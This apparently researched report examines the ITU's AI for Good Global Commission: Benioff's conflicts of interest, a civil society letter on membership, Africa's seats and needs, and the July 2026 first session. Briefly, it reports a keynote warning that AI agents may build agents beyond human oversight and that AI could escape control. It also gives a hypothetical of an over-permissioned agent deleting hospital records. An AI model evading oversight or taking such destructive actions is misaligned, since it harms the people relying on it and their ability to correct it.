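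The commissioners might, for example, have to choose between advising governments to require an independent laboratory test of every AI agent before a public service may use it and advising them to let vendors certify their own products. Self-certification would be quicker and cheaper for Salesforce. Independent tests would delay its sales, but might also help it if smaller competitors could not afford them. Benioff could sincerely favour either option, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether he had public safety or Salesforce's sales in mind.

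Governments are already important customers. The US Army has awarded Salesforce a ten-year contract worth $5.6 billion, according to a company announcement on Business Wire. A company that wants more public-sector work gains when its chief executive serves alongside presidents and ministers. However, the United States government is not on the Commission, and nothing links the Army contract to Benioff's role there.

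Salesforce also gains in reputation. The trade site Compare the Cloud headlined its article *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*, giving the company equal billing with a UN agency, although Salesforce has no formal role beyond Benioff's seat. Carey thinks Benioff's position shows that the business software industry wants to shape AI governance "from the inside".

Benioff's ability to help Salesforce is limited. He shares the leadership with Kagame and Bogdan-Martin, and Microsoft, which sells competing agents, would probably notice any attempt to favour his product. But Microsoft would have no reason to object to advice that helped everyone who sells agents. As co-chair, Benioff may also influence which questions the commission considers, and he described the first meeting's agenda to Axios.

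### Rules on conflicts of interest

Neither the *Strategic Overview* nor the *About Us* page contains a rule on conflicts of interest. ITU may have an unpublished one. By contrast, the General Assembly requires the experts on the Scientific Panel to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts.

Disclosure is useful because members' job titles reveal only some of their interests. Lu Zhang and Chamath Palihapitiya invest in other businesses, and ministers and heads of agencies may own shares. Benioff, who runs Salesforce, also owns *TIME*, a magazine that reports on AI companies and publishes rankings of influential people in AI. His ownership need not affect its journalism, but readers of its coverage of the Commission ought to know about the connection.

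Disclosure would not be enough for a co-chair who sells the product under discussion. ITU could require commissioners to stay out of drafting advice that directly affects their companies' products, but still let them give evidence. In Benioff's case, Kagame or Bogdan-Martin would then lead the work on AI agents. ITU could also bar companies from using their seats in advertising and publish the changes that each commissioner requested to a draft. When the co-chairs' initial term ends, ITU could choose a co-chair from outside the AI industry. It has not said how long the term is.

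ITU could start with its own website, where Benioff's biography says that Salesforce is "leading the Agentic AI revolution with Agentforce" and calls the product a "single, trusted platform". This reads like advertising, and Salesforce may well have supplied it. But because it appears on the website of a UN agency's commission on trust in AI, readers could mistake it for ITU's own judgment of the product.

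## Why did civil society groups object to the membership?

Some organisations were more worried about who was missing from the Commission than about its members' conflicts of interest. In the week of the first meeting, civil society groups and academics wrote an open letter to Bogdan-Martin, raising concerns that neither the Commission's members nor its leadership seemed to include "meaningful civil society and academic representation". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which signed the letter, announced it on 9 July 2026.

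The letter lists 37 organisations and 11 individuals as signatories, although two of the organisations, Amaranta and ONG Amaranta Chile, may be the same group. The organisations include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI and data; the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a global network of digital rights groups; and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington. David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, signed as an individual. More than half of the organisations are based in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

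The signatories welcomed the Commission's creation, praised ITU's record and called governments and industry "indispensable participants". They did not ask ITU to remove any executives. One signatory, the Global Network Initiative, has Google and Microsoft among its members.

### The argument from ITU's own history

The signatories based their case on the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN conference that ITU organised in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments there disagreed about who should oversee the Internet, especially the domain name system, which a non-profit company in California managed under an agreement with the US government. Some states wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. The Tunis text instead described Internet governance as a task for governments, companies and civil society "in their respective roles", and it led to the Internet Governance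 Forum, an annual meeting open to all of them. ITU still helps to run a yearly WSIS Forum, which met in Geneva in the same week as the Commission's first meeting. The Forum has a mandate until 2035, according to ITU.

In the letter ECNL published, the signatories call ITU one of the "principal custodians" of that legacy. They say the summit made the participation of engineers, academics and civil society a defining principle because governments and companies could not solve the problems of new technology alone.

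They also cite principles from NETmundial, a 2014 conference in São Paulo that Brazil hosted after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American online surveillance. Governments, companies, engineers, academics and campaigners agreed on a non-binding statement there. The signatories take from it the standard that participation should be "meaningful and accountable" and should extend to users. A panel that only invited a consumer group to give one speech would not meet this standard, because the group would have no say in the agenda or the conclusions. The signatories complain that civil society is too often invited just to observe, or to comment after others have set the priorities.

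The groups argue that, by this standard, the Commission's membership is "difficult to reconcile" with principles that ITU has promoted for two decades. They expect AI governance without civil society and academics to be less responsive, trusted and accountable, and ultimately less effective.

The history is accurate, but it does not bind ITU. The Tunis text is not a treaty, it deals with the Internet rather than AI, and it left authority over public policy with states. Two newer UN texts are more relevant, and Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group that signed the letter, had already quoted them in recommendations to the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN member states called for "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders" in governing AI. The General Assembly then reaffirmed the value of multistakeholder cooperation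 in its 20-year review of WSIS, and named civil society and academic communities among those who should take part.

Neither passage specifies how many seats any group should have on an advisory panel, so ITU broke no rule when it chose the commissioners. The charge of inconsistency is harder to answer because the Commission calls itself a "multistakeholder group".

### What the signatories asked for

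The signatories mainly asked for independent civil society and academic participation "within the Commission itself" from the outset. They also asked for permanent ways for other groups to contribute their expertise. For example, ITU could publish each draft call to action for comment and explain in writing why it rejected particular suggestions.

They also wanted ITU to clarify how the Commission relates to the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and other UN work. The Commission had written only that its work "will complement" theirs. This matters in practice to small organisations, which may only be able to afford one trip to Geneva a year and need to know which meeting to attend.

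The letter's 48 signatories did not specify a number of seats, propose candidates or suggest how to select them. That made the letter easier to agree on, but it also means ITU could appoint a single professor and say it had responded.

How critics are selected would matter a great deal, because an agency that picks its own may pick mild ones. ITU could copy the method of the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Non-profits and people affected by the diseases have voting seats on the fund's board and choose their own representatives. ITU also recently took part in a more open process. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that ITU, UNESCO and a UN office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats on the Scientific Panel. Its members include academics and people from civil society, according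 to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. A scientific body needs more academics than a panel of leaders does, but ITU could have invited nominations for both.

### Do Jesper Brodin and Father Eric Salobir meet the objection?

Two of the 44 founding members come from non-profits, so the Commission does have some members from outside government and business. The signatories seem to have been aware of this, since they wrote of an "apparent absence" of "meaningful" representation, and later of civil society's "limited presence".

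Brodin chairs The B Team, a non-profit of business leaders, and advises the IKEA Foundation. He previously ran Ingka Group, the company that owns most IKEA stores. He doesn't sell AI, so he may well be an independent voice on it, but he does not bring the perspective of a consumer group or a trade union.

Salobir is a better answer to the objection because he could reasonably count as a member of civil society. He is a Catholic priest who heads the Human Technology Foundation, which works on the ethics of technology, and ITU's list also describes him as an expert to the Holy See. Counting him would give civil society one of the 44 seats, compared with 27 for companies and investment firms.

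Appointing Brodin and Salobir does not address the lack of academics, and none of the 44 members has a university post listed beside their name. There is also no sign that other civil society groups chose either man or that either has to report back to them. The two appointments therefore weaken the claim that civil society is absent, but most of the objection still applies.

Defenders of the Commission could also point to its presidents and ministers. Benioff told Axios that the members would include people who "represent communities", and elected politicians have a stronger claim to do so than unelected campaigners. However, the signatories base their claim on expertise and on contact with people AI affects. Governments also use AI, sometimes to watch their critics. The Committee to Protect Journalists, another signatory, would probably raise that subject, which a minister is unlikely to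 do in front of other ministers.

### Would a wider membership improve the results?

Adding more civil society members could increase public trust in the Commission, since people would be less likely to assume that companies had dictated its advice.

It is harder to show that the recommendations themselves would improve. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, gave the best argument for this when she told Stokel-Walker that organisations working on the ground are "quickest to hear the voices of those who are affected". If the commissioners backed a chatbot for pregnant women, for example, the developer would test whether its medical advice was correct. A group such as the Women of Uganda Network might point out that many women borrow a phone from a husband or relative, who could then read the conversation. Executives and ministers might not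 think of this problem, which the partners could fix cheaply before the launch.

Evidence from other AI meetings is limited. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the government-led summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Civil society had little part in the first. The organisers of the Paris summit set up a multistakeholder steering committee and working groups, but these had varying influence, and access to the main event was restricted. India went further in 2026, with expert groups, civil society sessions on the official programme and entry for the general public, but the organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and executives. The final declaration did not address human rights or create a way to track whether governments and companies kept their voluntary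 commitments.

Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups are invited to speak more often but remain largely excluded from setting agendas and making decisions. Their account supports the signatories' view that consultation alone changes little. None of these summits gave civil society a share in decisions, so the account cannot show what would happen if one did. The four authors work for the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi, both of which signed the letter, so they are not neutral.

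An earlier dispute gives some reason to think that timely objections can help. In April 2025, seven organisations and three individuals complained that the UN's draft plans for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue gave governments too much control and civil society no structured role (ARTICLE 19, *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation*, 2025). They also asked the UN not to hold the first Dialogue in New York, where activists from some countries faced particular risks, and suggested Geneva. Three of the organisations, including APC, and one of the individuals later signed the letter about the Commission.

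The first Dialogue took place in Geneva, where APC's Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a keynote address (Chima, 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*). In the letter to Bogdan-Martin, APC and the other signatories praised the Dialogue's co-chairs for including civil society and academics. The 2025 complaint may not have caused any of this, since governments had their own views on the venue and format. But the critics had a public draft to comment on, whereas ITU does not appear to have published one for the Commission.

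A wider membership would also have drawbacks. A panel of 44 busy people is already large, and each addition would make agreement slower. Civil society groups also have different priorities, so one or two seats could not represent them all. The 5Rights Foundation campaigns for stronger protection of children online, while The Future of Free Speech warns against restrictions on expression. Both signed the letter, but they might well disagree about age limits for chatbots.

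Some campaigners would probably not want a seat. The digital rights group Access Now did not sign the letter and held a "counter-event" to the summit on 15 July. Its *Not AI for Good* criticised the UN's partnerships with technology companies that the organisers consider increasingly implicated in human rights abuses and armed conflict. For critics who hold that view, joining the Commission would lend it credibility without giving them enough votes to change its direction.

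Adding seats would therefore probably improve the Commission's image more than its work, unless the new members could propose topics and see drafts early.

### The change to the Commission's website

On its *About Us* page, in a copy stored on 30 June 2026, just before the launch, the Commission said that it brought together leaders "from government, business, civil society, and international institutions". In a copy stored on 19 August, the list no longer included civil society. The later version also includes the statement that new commissioners are to expand "the breadth of expertise and stakeholder perspectives".

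ITU has not explained either edit. The stored copies do not show whether ITU removed the words before or after the letter, or whether it made both changes at once. The shorter list describes the founding members more accurately. The promise of wider "stakeholder perspectives" could refer to civil society and academics, or just as easily to executives from other industries.

### ITU's response

ITU does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Bogdan-Martin told the summit on 8 July that "no single stakeholder can shape the future of AI alone", which is close to the signatories' own position, but she did not mention them or their complaint. ITU's closing press release two days later covered the Commission's first meeting but did not mention the letter either. The signatories had offered to meet her in Geneva that week. She may have accepted or replied privately, but neither side has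 announced a meeting.

ITU does not appear to have named any new commissioners since the launch. Civil society groups can attend the summit for free, but this does not admit them to the Commission's discussions. Bogdan-Martin, to whom the groups wrote, has been re-elected and so can still act on their requests.

Several signatories have continued to work through other UN bodies. On 31 July, five civil society coalitions published recommendations for future sessions of the Global Dialogue in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). In October, 80 organisations and experts endorsed another open letter, *Centering human rights in AI governance*, from MAP-AI, a project that two of the July signatories run. Its main recommendations, which do not mention the Commission, are that the UN use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to build agreement on AI, and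 that governments use their AI summits to hold companies and states to their promises.

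## How much say does the Commission give Africa and the Global South?

Africa has more government seats on the Commission than any other region, as well as one of the two co-chairs. African leaders therefore have a good chance of getting their concerns onto the agenda, but they control little of the money and computing power needed to act on them. Elsewhere in the Global South, no government from Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia or the Pacific has a seat.

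### Counting the African seats

Whitehead (2026) counted eight African members in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, an article on the news site iAfrica. These are most likely the eight commissioners who are nationals of African countries, but other ways of counting give lower totals.

| Rule | African seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Serves an African government | 4 | Kagame (Rwanda), Theofelus (Namibia), Tijani (Nigeria), Lawson (Togo) |
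| Works for any African organisation | 6 | The same four, plus Mataboge (African Union) and Mupita (MTN) |
| Has African nationality | 8 | The same six, plus Okonjo-Iweala (World Trade Organization) and El-Enany (UNESCO) |

Even the count by nationality is debatable. El-Enany is Egyptian, and ITU groups Egypt with the Arab States instead of Africa. James Manyika of Google was born in Zimbabwe, so Whitehead may have counted him as the eighth member.

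Six is probably the most useful count, because it covers the people who answer to an African government, institution or company. Okonjo-Iweala is a former finance minister of Nigeria and knows the continent's problems well, but as head of the World Trade Organization she has to serve all its members. Manyika works for Google. Mataboge has the broadest African mandate on the panel, since the African Union's member states elect its commissioners.

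Mupita's seat shows why a single total can mislead. The Nigerian trade publication Marketing Edge reported that his appointment had strengthened MTN's voice in global discussions of AI. MTN and its customers often benefit from the same policies, but a mobile operator might prefer subsidies for rural masts to cheaper data. Orange, Vodafone and Bharti have their head offices outside Africa but also run large businesses there, where their interests are much like MTN's.

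Six seats are 14 per cent of the Commission and eight are 18 per cent. Africa has roughly 19 per cent of the world's people, so its share of seats by nationality is close to its share of the population. Four of the eight national governments on the Commission are African.

### Regions without a government seat

The next table covers the 35 members who represent national governments or companies. It groups companies by the location of their head office, so Accenture, which is legally based in Ireland, counts as European.

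| Region | Governments | Companies and investment firms |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4 | 1 |
| Asia, except the Middle East | 2 | 5 |
| Europe | 2 | 8 |
| North America | 0 | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 0 |
| Middle East | 0 | 0 |
| Pacific | 0 | 0 |

North America has no government seat either, but it has nearly half the companies, including most of the AI developers. India has two companies and no minister. Latin America has no company or minister, although Cristiano Amon, head of the American chip designer Qualcomm, is from Brazil. The Broadband Commission, by contrast, had a Mexican co-chair, Carlos Slim.

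Developing countries do not all need the same things from AI. A plan focused on mobile coverage and electricity would suit much of rural Africa. In Brazil, where most people are already online, the government might care more about its dependence on foreign AI companies or about how well chatbots work in Portuguese. Nobody on the panel has the job of raising such points for Brazil.

The total for the whole Global South again depends on definitions. The AI for Good Global Commission's website has a list of developing countries that ITU used for ticketing at its 2024 summit. The list includes Kazakhstan, China and Singapore, which is one of the richest countries. By that list, six of the eight governments are from developing countries, and 12 of the 44 members work for a government, company or regional body from the developing world. Without Singapore's minister and the Singaporean company Grab,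 the totals fall to five governments and ten members.

ITU has promised more commissioners. Adding one minister each from Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia would make the panel far more representative without making it much larger.

### What a seat is worth

ITU has not published the Commission's voting rules. If a simple majority of the 44 founding members could approve a call to action, the eight African nationals would need 15 allies. If every member had to agree, a minister from Togo could block a statement as easily as Nvidia could, but she could not make Nvidia supply chips.

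Africa is better placed to influence which subjects the Commission takes up. Kagame chaired the first meeting with Benioff and Bogdan-Martin. ITU's staff prepare the papers, and ITU has reason to listen to African governments, which make up more than a quarter of its member states and have one vote each when members elect its leaders. The founding texts also cover subjects that African governments have raised elsewhere, such as the concentration of computing power.

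Mataboge told a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025 that the African Union wanted a "fair distribution of AI-related resources", according to The New Times' *Africa must not be left behind, Kagame tells AI summit*. She can now ask the people who run Amazon and Nvidia for the same thing, but they don't have to agree, and the Commission has no known budget to buy the resources if they refuse.

African members would be harder to ignore if they made one request together. Sunil Geness, who handles government affairs in Africa for the German software company SAP, argues that the continent's 54 countries should align where they can instead of negotiating separately. In SAP's *Africa's path to amplified AI influence on the global stage* (2026), he proposes an agenda that includes access to computing power, investment in skills, open standards and AI in local languages. SAP sells software to governments,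 so it would benefit if they spent more on technology, but Geness also asks for "accountable public procurement", which would make it harder for any supplier to win contracts through connections.

### How far behind Africa is

In 2025, 36 per cent of people in Africa used the Internet, compared with 77 per cent in Asia-Pacific and 70 per cent in the Arab States, according to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025). Because ITU counts Egypt among the Arab States, the African figure mainly covers countries south of the Sahara.

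Newer figures suggest that the gap remains wide. In November 2026, ITU (2026) estimated that 2 billion people worldwide were offline, down from the 2.2 billion it cited when it launched the Commission, though part of the fall comes from a revision of the 2025 estimate. In low-income countries, most of which are African, 32 per cent of people use the Internet, compared with 93 per cent in high-income countries, according to *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on the same data.

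The same data suggest that a panel interested in AI might start with cheaper handsets and mobile data, which might bring AI to more people, and sooner, than faster networks would. 5G networks cover only 4 per cent of people in low-income countries, against 86 per cent in rich ones, but a text chatbot doesn't need 5G, and 97 per cent of people worldwide live within reach of at least a 3G signal. Lack of a phone is a more basic obstacle, since only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own one.

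Internet use is growing fairly slowly in the least developed countries, a mostly African UN category. In 2025, 34 per cent of people there were online, and ITU put annual growth at 7.4 per cent. At that rate, Internet use would take almost ten years to double.

Africa is even further behind in computing capacity. Munga puts its share of the world's data-centre capacity at under 1 per cent, about a twentieth of its share of the world's population. A Kenyan start-up can still build an AI product using a data centre on another continent, but it pays a foreign company, usually in foreign currency, and may have to send sensitive data abroad.

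Munga's other figure, that 5 per cent of African AI talent can get the compute they need, better measures the problem researchers face. But it is less precise, because it depends on who counts as talent and how much compute they say they need. A student adapting a small model needs far less than a company training a large one.

Munga writes that Africa depends on models that "exclude their languages", but she doesn't say how many are excluded. Africa has around 2,000 languages, and how many of them AI serves depends on what a model is expected to do in each one. A model that can translate a greeting into Wolof may be useless for explaining a prescription in it. The Commission could agree on a test of useful tasks, such as medical questions or school lessons, and ask its six model developers to publish their results by language.

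### Kagame's case for Africa

Paul Kagame argued for African participation in a speech to the AI for Good Global Summit on 8 July. He said that by 2050 Africa will have the world's largest and fastest-growing workforce, and that its young people are already building successful AI products. Investing in them, he said, would be "a win-win for everyone". He concluded, according to the text published by his office, that for AI to serve humanity as a whole, "we must get it right in Africa and ...".

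He named three priorities:

- infrastructure, meaning computing power, connectivity and energy, which governments and companies should provide together
- skills, with schools and universities constantly reviewing the courses they offer
- accountability, with forms of AI governance that build trust and transparency instead of dividing countries further

The argument appeals to self-interest as well as fairness, which suits a panel with so many executives. A company that trains Nigerian engineers today may be able to hire them, or sell to their employers, in ten years. But a large workforce is an advantage only if there are jobs for it. Munga points out that African economies already have too few formal jobs for the talent they produce, and that youth unemployment has contributed to political unrest. If AI reduces demand for entry-level office work, Kagame's growing workforce could become a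 cause for alarm.

Kagame also said that Africans are "no longer satisfied to be passive consumers of technology" and want to build it and use it on a large scale. *'A Market, Not a Participant'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that his prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, made a similar distinction in September between countries that take part in the AI economy and those that are only a market for it.

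The distinction helps in judging the Commission's projects. If an American company gives a Rwandan hospital free use of its chatbot for a year, the hospital gets a tool and the company may gain a customer. If the company also lets Rwandan engineers adapt the underlying model and keep the result, Rwanda can build on it later. Both projects would count as wider access to AI under the Commission's broad mandate, but only the second would meet Kagame's goal.

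### Kagame as co-chair

Kagame, who had co-chaired the Broadband Commission for 16 years, said at the launch event that he had thought he "needed to take a break" but considered the new task worth taking on, according to KT Press' *'I Thought I Needed a Break'*. ITWeb Africa's *Kagame co-chairs global AI commission* (2026) presented his appointment as Africa taking "a leadership role" in AI governance. That is generous, since African governments do not appear to have chosen him and he has no authority to speak for them. He is unusually well connected, though. He chaired the African Union from 2018 to 2019 and the Commonwealth for two years from 2022, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *H.E. President Paul Kagame*.

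At home, Kagame has treated AI as a matter for central government. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026, and Whitehead (2026), in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, described it as the first institution of its kind in Africa. The agency is too new to judge. Rwanda also has a Health Intelligence Centre, which collects data from across the health system in real time and uses AI to predict disease outbreaks. Kagame told the summit that this leads to better policy decisions, though he gave no figures.

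He may be most useful to the Commission as chair of the board of Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development across the continent. The board includes 42 African heads of state, the African Union's infrastructure commissioner and the head of ITU. In November 2025 the board set up the Africa AI Council to recommend how the continent should develop and use AI, according to a sponsored announcement, allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

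Five commissioners already work together through Smart Africa. Kagame, Bogdan-Martin and Mataboge sit on its board, and Tijani and Lawson sit on the council. They could use Smart Africa to agree on a common African position before each of the Commission's annual meetings.

The council also has expertise that the Commission lacks. Its 15 members are seven ministers and eight independents, including a professor of data science at the University of Pretoria and the director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Smart Africa, the African Union and ITU chose them after an open call that drew more than 400 applications. But like the Commission, the council includes executives from Google, Microsoft and Orange.

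Trust is a serious weakness in Kagame's record. Human rights organisations have long accused his government of persecuting opponents and spying on critics, accusations it denies. Munga does not mention these accusations, but lists the use of technology to track down government critics among the harms the Commission should tackle. If the Commission takes up that subject, Kagame will be an awkward choice to lead the discussion. His defenders could reply that he is there mainly for his experience in getting people connected, and that a co-chair with influence over other African leaders is valuable even to people who dislike how he governs. That is a reasonable argument for his role on access, but another commissioner should lead on surveillance.

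### Munga's proposals

Munga's essay, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 28 July, is the fullest discussion of what the Commission could do for Africa. Munga works on Africa's digital policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and used to advise the government of Kenya. She asks what the Commission can deliver that the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and the WSIS Forum cannot. In answer, she points to its membership, which combines a large group of African policymakers with companies that could pay for and build things.

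Munga recommends that the Commission start with two existing documents, the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, rather than draw up new priorities for Africa. The strategy concentrates on agriculture, health, education and climate change. The declaration covers what countries need to build AI, such as talent, data, computing power and investment. Starting with these would save time and make it harder for companies to substitute their own preferences, though long lists of priorities also leave room to pick the easiest ones.

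She then identifies five issues for the Commission to work on.

**The AI divide.** Africa needs data centres, good data, skills and research, but it cannot use any of them well without electricity and Internet connections, which she calls "necessary preconditions".

**Money.** The Africa Declaration proposed a 60-billion-dollar AI fund, which had not yet started when Munga wrote. The African Development Bank estimates that Africa is 68 to 100 billion dollars short each year for infrastructure of all kinds, so even a full AI fund would hold less than one year's shortfall. Munga thinks the Commission could use its business members to attract private investment and "blended finance", in which public or charitable funders take on some of the risk so that private investors will join. For example, a development bank might agree to bear the first losses on a data centre in Lagos.

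The Commission's membership suits this proposal best, but it is also the proposal most likely to disappoint. Kagame's government hosted the 2025 Kigali summit that produced the declaration, yet the fund has started slowly, which suggests that his support is not enough to bring in investors. Investors will want customers who can pay, reliable power and predictable rules. The Commission can introduce them to ministers, but it cannot provide those conditions.

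**Laws and standards.** Munga sees the Commission as a place to promote shared standards while African countries move from AI strategies to legislation. Nigeria is already drafting an AI law, and its minister, Tijani, is a commissioner. At the 2025 summit, Kagame called the lack of a unified regulatory framework a significant barrier to AI in Africa, The New Times reported. Without one, a start-up with a tool for diagnosing crop disease might have to satisfy different rules in each country where it operates. Common rules would help, provided the companies on the panel did not write them in their own interest.

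Munga calls the practical use of AI urgent and wants young Africans to build AI products as well as use them. She cites Ethiopia's programme to train five million coders. She recognises that training alone will not create jobs, so she also asks for help with markets. The business users on the panel could help by buying from African start-ups.

The risks she lists include lost jobs, the concentration of AI in a few countries and the exploitation of data annotators, the workers who label the examples AI systems learn from. She also warns that spreading AI may reinforce this concentration, because it relies on the same few companies. This is the essay's most uncomfortable point, since her other proposals need those companies' help. She does not say what the Commission should demand in return for letting them expand.

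Munga makes a persuasive case for where the Commission should start, but a weaker one for why the companies would cooperate, because she sets no targets and assigns no tasks to particular members.

### What success could look like

A shared pool of computing power for African researchers would be one way to turn her first proposal into a project with named suppliers. The figures below are rough assumptions, chosen to show the scale.

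If Amazon, Google and Microsoft together set aside 1,000 advanced AI chips for five years, the chips could provide 8.76 million hours of computing time a year, or about 7 million at 80 per cent use. If a typical project needed 1,000 hours, enough to adapt a small existing model to another language, those 7 million hours could support about 7,000 projects a year. At a rental price of 3 dollars an hour, the full capacity would be worth about 26 million dollars a year, or 131 million over five years.

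That is affordable for companies that each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. It is also about 0.2 per cent of the proposed Africa AI Fund, so the project would not have to wait for the fund. But the pool would not make Africa a rival to the leading developers. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, more than four times what the pool would supply in a year.

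Several other commissioners could help. Nvidia could provide chips at cost, and MTN, Orange, Vodafone and Bharti could give universities cheap, fast connections. The three cloud companies could host the pool in their existing South African data centres. Running 1,000 chips would take a steady supply of perhaps one to two megawatts, and if governments wanted some of the machines in Kigali or Lagos, they would have to guarantee the power.

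The partners would also have to settle some harder questions before they began:

- **Who gets the time?** If the companies choose, they may favour future customers. The Africa AI Council could run the selection instead, with its company members standing aside, and reserve a share for universities outside the richest countries.
- **Who owns the results?** Researchers should keep the models they build and be able to move them to another supplier. Otherwise the pool would mostly train people to use one company's services.
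- **Where does the data go?** A hospital in Namibia may be unable to send patient records to South Africa without a legal agreement between the two countries.
- **What happens after five years?** The companies could hand over the machines, although they would be old by then, or promise a discounted price.

Cloud companies already give some universities free computing time, so a press release about more credits would be weak evidence that the Commission had made a difference. It would have made one if it secured more computing time for a fixed period and let Africans decide who used it. ITU could then repeat the survey of AI talent every year. If the share of researchers with enough compute rose from 5 to 25 per cent in five years, the African members could reasonably say that joining the Commission had been worthwhile.

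## What happened at the first session, and what has come of it?

The Commission held its first session on 8 July 2026, the day the AI for Good Global Summit formally opened. The co-chairs spoke in public beforehand, but the session itself was probably closed. Five months later, the Commission does not appear to have published a call to action, a pledge, a budget, a timetable or any minutes.

### The public events

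The summit began on 7 July with what ITU called "Day Zero", a programme of live demonstrations, start-up competitions and workshops. The formal opening followed on 8 July at Palexpo, Geneva's convention centre.

Bogdan-Martin's keynote was mainly about AI agents. She said that their traffic had overtaken human activity on the Internet, and that they might soon build other agents with little or no human oversight. She added that some people warn the next AI system could be the last one humanity can control. She also said that AI's electricity use was on track to more than double by 2030.

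The Commission's founding texts cover neither subject, but as vice-chair she could propose adding them. She did not do so in the keynote. In her prepared text, she mentioned the Commission only once, near the end, citing it and AI for Good's online community of more than 60,000 people as reasons for hope.

Halla Tómasdóttir, the President of Iceland, gave one of the opening addresses. She wanted young people to help make AI policy, and said that no generation should have to live with "decisions it has had no part in shaping", according to her office. The Commission plans to study how AI affects young people's judgment and learning, but none of its 44 founding members represents a youth organisation.

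Kagame gave a speech about investing in African AI. He probably gave it before the launch conversation with Benioff, because The New Times' report on the conversation, republished by allAfrica, links to an article about the speech.

Bogdan-Martin moderated the conversation. Kagame called for public-private cooperation and said that the Commission already had a clear vision and that its success would depend on "how we go about the business of this delivery process". Neither he nor Benioff is reported to have described that process.

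Benioff said that only a multistakeholder dialogue could produce a shared understanding of how to move forward. He also argued that technology is never good or bad in itself, and that "it's what we do with technology that matters". This is true of general-purpose tools such as language models, which can help a doctor or a fraudster. But the argument can also shift attention from the companies that make AI to the people who use it. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records because its developer gave it too much access, the hospital may have done nothing wrong. Benioff's "we" could include developers, and the Commission would need to include them to say anything useful about trust.

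### The meeting itself

The Commission met after the conversation, according to paulkagame.rw, the Rwandan president's website. Kagame chaired the meeting with Benioff and Bogdan-Martin.

His website also quotes him as telling the commissioners that "connectivity is no longer the end goal" and that AI would redefine health care, education and energy. He called their task urgent and warned that they would face challenges. The site does not say when he spoke, but a Rwandan news report, Umunota's *Kagame launches global AI commission* (2026), places very similar remarks at the opening of the Commission's first session. Umunota's wording differs, and it wrongly says the Commission met after the summit, which ran until 10 July, so the president's website is the safer source for his words.

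ITU had justified the Commission mainly by pointing to the 2.2 billion people who were offline. Kagame, by contrast, presented Internet access as a step towards something else, though Umunota reports that he still considered it essential. The two views are compatible but could lead to different spending. A government that treats access as the goal might pay for more mobile masts, while one that treats it as a starting point might pay for digital health records that an AI system can use.

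The commissioners' comments after these opening remarks are unknown, because ITU does not appear to have published a recording or transcript and the press reports do not describe any debate. This suggests that the meeting was closed, although ITU has not said so. There are good reasons to hold a closed meeting, since an executive might admit in private that a product had failed in a particular country, or a minister might admit that a national AI strategy had no funding. But a closed meeting makes a written summary more important, because outsiders have no other way to learn what the members agreed.

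### Who attended

Published accounts place only four of the 44 founding members at the meeting: Kagame, Benioff, Bogdan-Martin and Tómasdóttir. ITU has not released an attendance list, so it is unclear whether the other 40 came in person, joined by video, sent deputies or stayed away.

The musician will.i.am was in Geneva and took part in several summit events that week, so he could easily have attended the session, but ITU mentions him only as a goodwill ambassador for its skills programme. Press coverage names President Alar Karis of Estonia as a member, but there is no report that he attended and no published statement from him about the session. Benioff seems to be the only executive whose remarks about the Commission were reported that day.

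Who attends matters because a chief executive can make a promise during the session, while a deputy would usually have to check with head office first.

An attendance list would also show how seriously the members take their role. Spending a day in Geneva takes a chief executive much more effort than lending a name to a launch announcement, so if most members came, that would be modest evidence that they intend to do some work.

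### The call for "urgent action"

ITU wrote in its closing press release on 10 July that commissioners "called for urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions" and highlighted AI's potential to address global challenges. IISD's summary of the week includes almost the same sentence, so it is not independent confirmation.

These were already the Commission's three subjects. In its launch announcement on 2 July, reprinted by IT Edge News, ITU had said that the members would help to "strengthen trust, expand access, and unlock AI's potential to solve real-world challenges". ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) used nearly the same words on the day of the meeting. The outcome adds little to those texts beyond the word "urgent", which Kagame had used in his own remarks.

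The statement also does not meet the Commission's definition of a call to action, because it contains priorities but no concrete initiatives. It calls for urgent action on trust but does not specify who should act, what they should do or by when, so nobody can check whether a company has responded. If the commissioners had instead asked every company on the panel to report serious failures of its AI agents to ITU before the 2027 summit, journalists could check which companies had done so.

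A first meeting of this size could not have settled much. ITU has not said how long it lasted, but if all 44 members attended and it ran two hours, each would have had less than three minutes to speak. They may have spent the time on introductions and left the detailed work for later.

The Commission's website shows no sign of that later work. A copy of its home page stored on 11 August has no statement from the meeting. On 19 August, its *About Us* page described plans for calls to action but did not include one. No such document seems to have appeared elsewhere since, and the promised new commissioners remain unnamed.

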